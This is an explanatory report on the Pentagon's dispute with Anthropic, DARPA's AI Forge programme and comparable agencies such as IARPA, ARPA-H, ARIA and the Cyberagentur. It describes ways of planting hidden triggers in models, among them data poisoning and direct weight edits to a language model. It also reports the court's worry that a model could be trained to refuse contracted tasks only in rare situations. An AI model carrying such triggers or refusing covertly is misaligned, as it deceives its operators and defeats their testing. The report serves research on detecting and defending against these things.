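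On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company. His department made the designation formal on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

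Contractors were unsure what the order meant. The formal letter covered products for national security systems, a much narrower scope than Hegseth had announced. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers concluded the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

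In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to an agreement, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

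The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

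The judges disagreed partly about how much to trust the Pentagon's fears. Anthropic cannot change, watch or shut down a copy of Claude once the military has installed it, but it could in principle train a new version to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version before they use it. Those tests would catch an obvious refusal, but might miss one that appears only in rare situations, just as ordinary tests miss the hidden triggers that IARPA studies. Because this weakness applies to every company's models, it cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic, a decision that rested on distrust of the company.

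On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would rehear it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the same court reversed rulings in the government's favour.

Anthropic argues that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If companies come to believe this, some may avoid even harmless DARPA projects. So far they have not retreated, and by May 2026 SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google had signed new agreements with the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share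 AI models with US government*.

### How hard is it to replace a supplier?

The dispute also tested how much the military depends on one AI company. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its organizations 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 11 September officials were still moving classified work to other models and expected to finish by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The switch would therefore take about seven months, which is tolerable in peacetime but a long wait if a supplier fails or withdraws during a war.

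Organizations that already used several models had less to fear. Lockheed Martin told Fortune that it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models. Most finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge could also have switched models fairly easily, since five of the seven used the same program to send requests to different companies' models.

Changing models can still make the results worse. In Intel's tests for TRACTOR, a team that had to switch from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.4 would have had ten fewer correct translations at the first attempt, at least until it adjusted its methods. Teams can depend on cloud providers too. The finalists, for example, relied on the contest's Azure environment.

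Having several suppliers does not help if they all raise their prices or insist on the same restrictions. DARPA can limit this risk by doing some of its research on open models, as it does in AIQ, because it can keep a copy of an open model and continue to use it whatever the developer decides. However, open models may be weaker than the best commercial ones.

A bipartisan Senate bill would require new reporting rules and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). With better reporting, the Pentagon could see where it relies too heavily on one company, although it would still have to pay for an alternative.

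### Did the dispute affect DARPA's research?

There is no public evidence that any DARPA programme lost access to Claude, changed its methods or dropped a team because of the dispute. The AI Cyber Challenge had ended six months before the designation.

The Pentagon's orders were broad enough to include DARPA. The March memorandum covered all of the department's systems and networks, and required its organizations to write the ban into current and future contracts with defence companies. DARPA is part of the department, and its director reports to Michael, who wrote the case for the designation.

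Researchers had reason to be careful even before anyone enforced the ban. Buntz describes compliance officers at contractors and federally funded laboratories who were unsure whether researchers could still use Claude to summarize papers or correct code. Some organizations froze new uses of Claude, separated their accounts by contract or tested other models. For example, a university group with one DARPA contract and one medical research grant might have needed different tools for each, or might have given up Claude altogether to avoid mistakes.

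At least one DARPA performer seems to have continued using Claude. Intel's TRACTOR team reported experiments with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first released to outside organizations in April 2026, a month after the designation. This does not prove that DARPA's contracts were exempt, because Intel might have paid for the experiments itself, or its lawyers might have read the order narrowly.

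Other parts of the government also kept working with Anthropic on software security. NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos around April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

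## How is AI Forge meant to join companies, universities and government?

AI Forge is a DARPA programme that offers universities money for one-year research projects on weaknesses in AI that matter to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Under the plan, AI companies contribute models, computing power and advice, and government agencies supply the problems. DARPA developed the programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and with the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models.

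### From a sentence in a plan to a forum

The programme stems from one sentence in America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, in which the White House called on DARPA to lead a technology programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, together with the NSF and the testing centre. Before the plan came out, the Federation of American Scientists had urged the government, in *Emerging Technology*, to use it to prioritise AI assurance and security research.

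At DARPA's workshop in January 2026, eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 agencies agreed on a list of problems. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan. On 1 June it published the resulting 15 research challenges and asked universities what they could contribute. The programme manager, Matthew Marge, announced both in a letter to researchers, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. Supporters reposted the letter on LessWrong, a website popular with AI safety researchers, because they hoped the programme would lead the military to use research on making AI do what people intend.

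A forum of universities, companies and agencies will choose and oversee AI Forge's projects. DARPA's hypothesis for the programme is that "pre-competitive" research can speed up AI adoption by industry and government. Pre-competitive research covers problems that rival companies can work on together without giving away a commercial advantage.

### The fifteen challenges

Each of the three research areas has five challenges. In plain words, these are the ones for interpretability and robustness:

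| Interpretability | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|
| Find the mechanisms inside a model that cause its decisions | Make models that tolerate poisoned training data |
| Trace a failure that appears only after many steps, without looking inside the model | Defend against attackers, including AI systems, that probe a model and adapt |
| Generate explanations automatically and check that they are true | Keep a group of AI agents working when an attacker controls some of them |
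| Reconstruct why an AI agent planned and took a series of actions | Protect a model that keeps learning while in use |
| Judge scientific results from AI systems that know more than their human checkers | Develop tests reliable enough to decide whether to deploy a system |

The control challenges concern keeping AI systems within the limits that their operators set, and correcting or stopping them when they go wrong.

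### Finding the cause of a decision

DARPA complains that many interpretability methods find only correlations. Suppose an AI model sorts 1,000 warnings from a military computer network and marks 100 as urgent. A researcher finds a signal inside the model that is strong for 90 of those 100. The signal may cause the model to mark warnings as urgent, or it may only respond to something else urgent warnings have in common, such as their length.

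To find out, she can switch the signal off and run the same warnings again. If 80 of the 100 are no longer urgent, but switching off other signals of similar strength changes only three, the signal very probably helps cause the decision. A small effect would be harder to interpret, because another part of the model may have taken over the signal's function.

A solution to DARPA's challenge would also have to let operators predict what the model will do. The researcher might take 200 new warnings and predict which ones the model will wrongly mark as urgent. She would have to be right more often than a colleague who had studied only the model's past answers. Her predictions should stay accurate under stress, such as when an attacker floods the network with false alarms. Her method must also detect when the model's internal logic changes during use.

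### Living with poisoned data

The robustness challenge on training data is based on the view that nobody can guarantee the integrity of a collection as large as the internet. DARPA also warns that a small, constant number of manipulated files may be enough to plant a hidden trigger, however large the collection is. For example, if an attacker needed to manipulate 300 files in a collection of a billion, developers who checked a million files at random would have about a three-in-four chance of finding none of them.

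DARPA therefore wants models that stay safe even though some of their data is bad. Developers can guarantee this for simple classifiers with a known method. They divide the training files into 1,000 piles by a fixed rule, train a separate model on each pile, and let the models vote. Suppose 600 vote "tank" and 400 vote "bus". Each file the attacker plants ends up in one pile, so it can change at most one vote and narrow the lead by two. The attacker needs at least 100 planted files to force a tie, no matter what is in them.

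This method would not work for a frontier model, because each of the 1,000 models would learn from only 0.1% of the data. The guarantee would also fail against an attacker with 300 files. A solution to the challenge would have to set a similar limit on the attacker's influence without making the model much less capable. The researchers would also have to state which attacks the limit covers, including how many files the attacker can plant and at which stage of training. Judging by GARD, DARPA's earlier programme on fooling AI models, they should expect someone to design an attack against their particular defence.

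DARPA would also welcome a less ambitious test that reveals a hidden trigger through the model's behaviour, even if nobody can find the poisoned files.

### How a university gets a project

The forum's rules are on a website run by the software company GovSignals. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a funding cycle works as follows:

1. A university joins the forum.
2. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the forum, sends its members a call for abstracts.
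3. The university submits one abstract of up to five pages about one challenge.
4. The Governing Council, which DARPA leads with the NSF, chooses some of the teams for a Pitch Day.
5. Those teams present their ideas, preferably in person, and the council selects the winners.
6. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
7. The team works for twelve months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

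New calls should come about every six months, and a university that loses can try again.

Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, so its own administrators make the first selection. Carnegie Mellon has many AI research groups, but gets the same single abstract as a small college. Groups that are not chosen can still join another university's bid, since joining does not count towards the limit. National laboratories and the research centres that some universities run for the military cannot take part. This is a little surprising, because DARPA's *Request for Information* (2026) had asked universities about their ties to such centres as a source of engineering help.

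That June request mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million per project. The cap covers salaries, students' tuition, travel and the university's overheads. If overheads add 50% to a project's direct costs, for example, $1 million remains for the research. Computing is separate from the cap. Applicants estimate how much computing or model credit they need, and in the first cycle they get it through the cloud rather than running the models on their own machines.

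Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers may join in other roles, so a scientist on an H-1B work visa could be the technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and identity documents and be approved before the pitch stage. This could slow laboratories with mostly foreign students, but AI Forge is far more open than the Top Secret Bordeaux programme, which excludes all foreigners.

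DARPA wants agreements signed quickly. It asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being chosen. At a pitch day on AI and biotechnology in December 2024, described in DARPA's *Same day awards*, it selected 42 of 77 presenters and showed it could sign agreements the same day. Of the 42 winners, 29 had never worked for DARPA before.

### Progress by late November 2026

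DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its June request. This mainly shows that universities would like to be eligible for the money, since a response was at most eight pages long and committed the university to nothing. DARPA's claim that the responses prove "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme is too strong.

In late August the forum's website listed 129 institutions, including MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley but not Stanford or Princeton. It showed no active projects or published results. The first call had already closed, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

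There is no public sign of an award since then. On 25 November, the forum's home page listed no winners and still showed 23 October, a month past, as the date for a new schedule. The council may have chosen teams without announcing them. DARPA expects to fund "several" projects a year. Even ten projects at the first-cycle cap would cost $15 million, excluding computing, or about 0.35% of DARPA's 2026 budget.

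The agenda has changed faster than the projects have progressed. The version for the second cycle, which GovSignals displayed in November, has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth area, AI assurance. This area covers whether people can justify continuing to trust a system as conditions change. The challenge of checking scientific results moved to this area from interpretability. Poisoned training data no longer has its own heading, although it could fit under a broader challenge about keeping AI secure after an attacker has compromised it.

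### Which companies have committed anything?

No company has publicly committed models or computing to AI Forge, as far as the programme's own documents show. DARPA's report and its request to universities mention the eight companies at the workshop without naming them. The forum's website lists 13 government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, but no companies.

Marge (2026) showed the companies as a scientific advisory board in *Frontier AI for National Security*, a talk to language researchers in August. His diagram includes model credits, computing and company liaisons. In return, the companies would apparently get early software, access to intellectual property, contact with talented researchers, and DARPA's help in getting clearances for secure facilities.

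In June DARPA told universities that company representatives would see their responses only "upon their future participation in the forum", which suggests that companies had yet to join. In October its programme page still listed reasons for companies to take part, such as greater credibility in national security and a chance to shape how people verify AI systems. It is therefore unclear who will supply the models that first-cycle applicants had to include in their estimates. Universities might be unable to use Claude in these projects even if Anthropic offered it for free, because the Pentagon bars Anthropic's products from defence work.

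The type of access matters as much as the amount. A customer who uses a commercial model through the cloud normally sees only its answers. That is enough to study failures from the outside, but the researcher in the network example has to switch off a signal inside the model. She would need a company to give her deeper access or run the experiment for her. She could instead rent cloud computers and study an open model, but her results might not apply to the strongest commercial models. Research on poisoned data has a similar problem because the team has to train models, not just test finished ones.

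### Can one-year projects keep up with the companies?

AI companies replace their models much faster than a university can finish a project. Marge told his audience that new models no longer come out only once a year. His slides list Claude Opus 4.5 for November 2025 and Claude 4.6 for February 2026, a gap of three months. Each project lasts twelve months, so at that pace a company would release about four new versions during one project. The slides also advertise "6-month venture cycles", but this seems to refer to the time between calls rather than the length of a project.

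The companies and agencies agreed on the problems at a workshop in January 2026, but no project was active in late August. A project that ran for twelve months would therefore end in late August 2027 at the earliest, about 19 months after the workshop. The Federation of American Scientists had warned that traditional procedures could leave federal work on AI "perpetually behind the curve".

How much the delay matters depends on what a project produces. A finding about what one signal does in one model may be worthless as soon as the company trains a replacement, but the company could apply a good method for finding such signals to each new model. For example, the testing approach that researchers used to break published defences against altered images in 2018 still worked on newer defences two years later.

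A proof that poisoned data can have only a limited effect could take a year and still apply to models that nobody has built yet. The programme is less suited to problems that companies work on every day, such as blocking the latest trick for misleading an AI assistant. Companies would probably have installed several defences of their own before a professor had demonstrated one.

Even a lasting result has to reach the engineers who could use it. A company liaison could help by trying a method on an unreleased model during the project and telling the team what went wrong. Students may also bring the method to companies they later join. The open-source licence makes adoption easier, but it also gives companies less reason to join the forum, because they can use the published software without contributing.

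The hypothesis will have real support if a developer adopts a project's method for its own models and would not otherwise have had one as good. The most likely candidates are tests and tools that a company's engineers can run on every new model without the university's help.

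## How do similar agencies fund this research?

Four other agencies fund research similar to DARPA's work on AI security. IARPA serves the US intelligence agencies, and ARPA-H works on health. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a civilian body modelled on DARPA. The Cyberagentur is a state-owned company that Germany's defence and interior ministries set up in 2020 to fund cybersecurity research.

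| | Whom it serves | Budget | Who steers a programme | Role of companies | Openness of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | The armed forces | $4.322 billion (2026) | One program manager | Contractors, donors, advisers | From open source to Top Secret |
| IARPA | Intelligence agencies | Not published | One program manager | Research firms lead teams with universities | TrojAI published models, test software and a full report |
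| ARPA-H | Patients and hospitals | $1.5 billion (2024) | One program manager | Small specialist firms alongside universities | The contest it co-funded produced open-source systems |
| ARIA | The British public and economy | £220 million (2026–27) | One programme director | Start-ups and small firms; many awards go to academics | Open-source tools, but freedom of information law does not cover the agency |
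| Cyberagentur | German security authorities | About €42 million over four years for one programme | A department of the agency | Small specialist firms and institutes | Open-source tools planned |

ARIA's budget is due to reach £400 million in 2029–30, according to DSIT, the UK's science ministry. That would be about an eighth of DARPA's current budget.

### TrojAI and the problem of hidden triggers

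IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 to find trojans in finished models. Trojans are hidden triggers, such as a yellow square that makes a classifier label a tank as a bus. An intelligence agency that gets a model from a supplier or a public website usually cannot inspect the training data, so the researchers had to look for trojans using only the model itself.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how varied these attacks have become. A trigger can be a printed patch, a phrase, or a colour filter like those in photo apps. Attackers can also add a trigger without poisoning the training data. One method edits a language model's weights directly, using 15 ordinary examples and an altered copy of each, and in many cases the resulting trigger works almost every time.

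Four teams worked on detection. Their leaders were the chip designer Arm, the research institutes ICSI and SRI International, and the defence contractor Peraton. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested their work in repeated contests, for which it built 19,264 models in 27 sets. About half of the models contained a trojan. A typical round went as follows:

1. NIST trained clean and trojaned models for one kind of task and released some of them with the answers.
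2. Each team wrote a detector, a program that estimates the probability that a model contains a trojan.
3. The team sent the detector to NIST, which ran it on hidden models with the network disconnected. A team could try again roughly every 12 hours.
4. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, where teams from outside the programme could also compete.
5. In most rounds NIST held back a third set of models, to check whether a team had merely tuned its detector to the hidden test.

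The first round, in June 2020, gave teams 1,000 image classifiers to learn from. A round on large language models in April 2024 gave them 12, and some later rounds gave them only one clean model and one trojaned one. Having fewer models made the task more realistic, because a buyer who suspects a model seldom has a thousand similar ones to compare it with.

The programme also had to change its scoring. At first NIST used a measure that penalised a wrong answer given with 99% certainty about five times as heavily as the same answer given with 60% certainty. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities, which didn't help them find more trojans, so the programme switched to a measure that did not depend on those probabilities.

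### What the detectors achieved

The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's numerical weights, such as extreme values in one layer, without running the model. Trigger inversion works backwards to find the trigger, for example by searching for the smallest patch that makes a classifier label every picture "bus". A small square is enough in a trojaned model, while a clean model may need a patch that covers half the picture. Inversion needs far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it more successful, especially as models grew.

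The new measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a detector finds a random trojaned model more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. ICSI's weight analysis had these results:

| Models examined | AUC |
|---|---|
| Malware detectors (three rounds) | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 |
| Agents trained by trial and error (two rounds) | 0.99 and 0.95 |
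| Language models that answer questions | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | 0.75 |

In the April 2024 round on large language models, the best four teams all scored a perfect AUC of 1. But there were only 12 hidden models, and NIST had included trojaned models only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers ran the same four detectors on models with weaker triggers, the worst result was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker triggers typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05. Weak triggers are still dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. A trigger that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

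High scores in a contest where half the models contain trojans can also make a detector seem more useful than it would be. Suppose a detector catches 95% of trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If an agency uses it to scan 10,000 models, ten of which contain trojans, the detector will probably catch nine or ten of those but also flag about 500 clean models. Only about one in fifty flagged models would contain a trojan.

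False alarms also persisted in TrojAI because clean models sometimes learn shortcuts that behave like trojans. For example, a model whose training images show cows only on grass may treat a green background as evidence of a cow. An attacker can exploit this shortcut even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". Detecting them makes the detectors more useful as general safety tools, since the flaws need fixing either way, but it also makes an alarm much weaker evidence of sabotage.

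### Removing a trojan, and the programme's conclusions

Late in the programme, the teams also tried to repair trojaned models. NIST scored a repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × M₁/M₀

A is how often the trigger works and M is the model's score on ordinary tasks, before (0) and after (1) the repair. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 40% and lowers the ordinary score from 60 to 54, the fidelity is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. The best entry on the language model leaderboard in the final report scored 0.52, not far ahead of the 0.45 scored by what was apparently NIST's own basic sample program.

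Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting trojans is feasible but that removing one completely without damaging the model remains unsolved. Detectors built for images often failed on language, and many depended on details of a particular round. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. The report calls large language models a "security crisis" because they have too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase. It advises organizations to test models before using them in critical systems, check where they came from, and keep monitoring them.

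The four perfect scores are consistent with the warning about language models, because the largest models in TrojAI had nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and most of the triggers were simple. TrojAI's results therefore support careful screening of small models from outside suppliers, but they give little reason to think that anyone could certify a frontier model as free of trojans.

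### Why a health agency paid for a hacking contest

ARPA-H joined DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in March 2024 and committed $20 million to prizes and to putting the results into use. It joined because of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand money. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that such attacks on American healthcare rose 300% in a decade. Hospitals have had to send patients elsewhere, and some have closed permanently. The agency also links the attacks to an 81% increase in cardiac arrest cases, but does not say where or when the increase was measured.

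A contest that DARPA was already running could help ARPA-H protect hospitals, because they use much of the same open-source software as everyone else. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, was also a program manager at ARPA-H. When ARPA-H awarded six contracts under DIGIHEALS, another of his programs, he said that neither national security work nor the market was addressing security weaknesses in health systems, according to the agency.

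A software fix protects patients only once it is installed on the devices they use. According to ARPA-H, companies often patch consumer products within days or weeks, but medical technology can take more than a year to patch at scale. A hospital has a huge number of connected devices and few technicians, and it can't easily take a device out of use to test a patch. If it has 300 infusion pumps of one model, for example, someone has to check that the new software still delivers the right dose before installing it on all of them.

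ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme will spend more than $50 million on tools for hospital technicians, according to the agency. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* describes several of the projects. Aarno Labs, a Boston company, is working on automatic repairs with formal proofs. Galois wants to address flaws by modifying devices and the networks around them, with as little effect on patients as possible. Georgia Tech is building a platform that finds, tracks and fixes vulnerabilities using emulation (software that imitates a device). Each team's funding depends on meeting its milestones.

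UPGRADE addresses the stage that gave the AI Cyber Challenge's teams the most trouble, which was installing repairs on machines that people depend on. DARPA could have funded this too, since military hospitals use the same pumps, but the problem is marginal to its mission of preventing military surprise and central to ARPA-H's.

### ARIA and Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with a more ambitious aim than securing software. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that people could use powerful AI in critical systems with mathematical guarantees. For an AI system that controls a power grid, for example, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a rule, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. The AI would have to supply a proof that its control plan obeyed the rule, and a "gatekeeper" would block any plan without a valid proof.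 ARIA hoped a successful demonstration would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

ARIA's programme has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. It originally had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA intended to give £18 million for the machine learning part to a single non-profit organization, and funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

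ARIA then cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. According to Dalrymple's account in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), commercial models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and he thought he would probably reject every applicant. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools.

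ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann accepts that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software.

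The decision to stop funding a specialised AI model looks right in hindsight, because in October 2026 Claude, a general commercial model, wrote security proofs for 123 software libraries. But teams had spent months on proposals for an award that nobody received, and the programme gave up much of its original purpose of controlling dangerous AI. Proving that a firewall is correct is valuable, but it does not restrain a powerful model released without a gatekeeper.

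ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, offered £20 million. The teams building the software work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks writing and verifying a piece of software, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and everyone then reviews the result and chooses a harder target. The red team can watch the builders throughout, but a week is short for attacking several systems. The hackers in DARPA's HACMS programme, which ARIA cites as its precedent, had six weeks with a rebuilt quadcopter.

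ARIA has since chosen eight projects worth £22 million in total, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The call excludes attacks that rely on badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or deceiving people, so it would not cover a backdoor like the one a trusted maintainer planted in XZ Utils. ARIA estimates that the attacks the call does cover cause 30 to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

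### Germany's Cyberagentur

The Cyberagentur funds similar mathematical research more steadily. Its programme on provable cybersecurity will spend about €42 million over four years, after five preliminary studies, according to the agency's *Secure systems*. In January 2025, the agency announced contracts for five projects.

One of these projects is PROTECT, which the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinates from Bremen. Its funding is about €9.15 million before tax, paid in four yearly instalments until December 2028, according to the German science news service idw. The partners include three universities, the Paris company Cryspen, which makes verified encryption software, and LUBIS EDA, which uses formal methods to check chip designs. The partners plan to release open-source tools that small and medium-sized companies can use without hiring experts in formal proof.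 DARPA's PROVERS programme has much the same goal, but its first customers are military contractors.

ARIA changes course much faster than PROTECT. It cancelled an £18 million award after a few conversations, and in its *Annual report and accounts 2025–26* its chair describes redirecting money from failed projects as "the essence of good stewardship". PROTECT has a four-year plan that dates from before AI could write proofs for whole libraries. Long contracts let a university hire doctoral students and finish difficult work, while short ones suit a field where the tools change every few months. The German programme will need some way to adopt the new models to keep its methods from looking old by 2028.

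### Does a civilian mandate change the work?

Whether an agency is military or civilian affects its choice of problems more than its methods. DARPA, ARIA and the Cyberagentur all fund formal verification, but DARPA started with helicopters and drones. The Cyberagentur opened a call in April 2026 for a score that would let ordinary users compare the security of different programs, according to its *No More Blind Trust in Software* (2026). A military agency would have little reason to fund that. IARPA, though not civilian, also chose a problem that its customers face, since intelligence agencies often have to use models they did not train.

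An agency's mandate has less effect on who does the research. Galois and Georgia Tech work for both DARPA and ARPA-H, and SRI International works for both DARPA and IARPA. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS at DARPA, now runs ARIA. The field is small, so agencies with different missions fund many of the same people. This spreads good methods quickly, but it also means that the agencies' programmes provide less independent evidence than they would if each funded different researchers.

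ARIA funds some people whom DARPA would be less likely to fund. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists two independent researchers, as well as academics in Italy and Estonia. Still, more than 80% of ARIA's money goes to teams in the UK, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2026). Cyberagentur reports that Germany's provable security programme includes the New Zealand firm Kry10 and its Australian partner Proofcraft. A programme as secret as DARPA's Bordeaux could not accept either firm.

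Frontier AI companies did not lead any of the TrojAI teams and have no part in PROTECT, but their models have still changed agencies' research programmes. TrojAI could begin serious work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its Llama model in February 2023, and ARIA abandoned its machine learning plans because commercial models had overtaken them.

### Public contests elsewhere

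None of the four agencies has yet run its own public contest on the scale of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, though ARPA-H helped fund that one. TrojAI had a leaderboard open to outsiders, but leaderboards attract fewer people than multimillion-dollar prizes awarded at a convention, and Reese and colleagues admit that they had hoped for more involvement from the research community.

As a scientific test, however, TrojAI was better in some respects. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had only two scored rounds, which are hard to compare. TrojAI ran many rounds, held back some models to expose overfitting, and left thousands of models for other researchers to use. NIST could also rerun old detectors on new models, which revealed that the detectors were weaker against less reliable triggers. The AI Cyber Challenge produced working systems and publicity, and a later contest could do the same while making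 results easier to compare if the organizers reused part of the test from year to year.

ARIA plans the closest equivalent, an arena where AI agents will run small businesses that trade, make payments and operate machines. The arena is part of its Scaling Trust programme, which has nearly £50 million. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* promises a prize pool of several million pounds for both teams that run successful businesses and red teams that demonstrate weaknesses. ARIA now expects the arena to open in early 2027 instead of the third quarter of 2026, according to *Scaling Trust*.

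## Does this research prevent strategic surprise?

The case that DARPA's security research prevents strategic surprise rests on three premises:

1. Early public research shows what is coming before rivals use it.
2. Publishing defensive tools helps defenders more than attackers.
3. Hardened software limits the damage when a surprise comes anyway.

The argument can hold even if some of its three premises are false. Hardened software would limit the harm from a new capability even if nobody had predicted it. But if publishing tools helps attackers more than defenders, a successful programme could leave the country less safe than no programme. In 2026, AI models became much better at breaking into computers, which tested all three premises.

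### Did the AI Cyber Challenge give early warning?

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023 and named the winners in August 2025. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the danger. By early May, the White House was considering rules for releasing new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

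The contest's finalists were much calmer. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that Mythos was "very cool", but that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". Theori sells a competing product, so he had a reason to play down the news. Still, the contest's results had been public for eight months, and they showed that AI systems could find and repair flaws in real software.

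The warning did not prepare policymakers, so Mythos counts as a surprise under Langan Riekhof and Lin's definition. Two federal agencies had run the contest and publicized its results, but governments were still working out their response when Mythos appeared.

The contest also did not test the important skill of exploiting a flaw after finding it. In the earlier example of a program with room for a 64-letter name, crashing the program with a longer name is much easier than using that name to take over the computer. The contest required only the crash, so its results gave little warning of how soon AI would be able to exploit the flaws it found.

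AI made its clearest jump in exploiting security flaws, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this ability, and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The trend would have predicted such a model around November 2026, so the surprise was in its timing, as with the first Soviet atomic bomb.

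Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 large organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits through Project Glasswing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The finalists were therefore probably right that finding flaws with AI was not new, but finding flaws was only part of what had changed.

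Specialists also misjudged the speed of progress. In late March 2026 Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several technology companies, said that AI was finding flaws at an exponential rate but not yet turning them into sophisticated attacks, which he thought might take another six months or a year (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eleven days later.

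### The UK's hardest test

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, strongly suggest that the alarm was not overblown. A month after the announcement, some security specialists thought it was, according to Insurance Journal.

In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, a nearly sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

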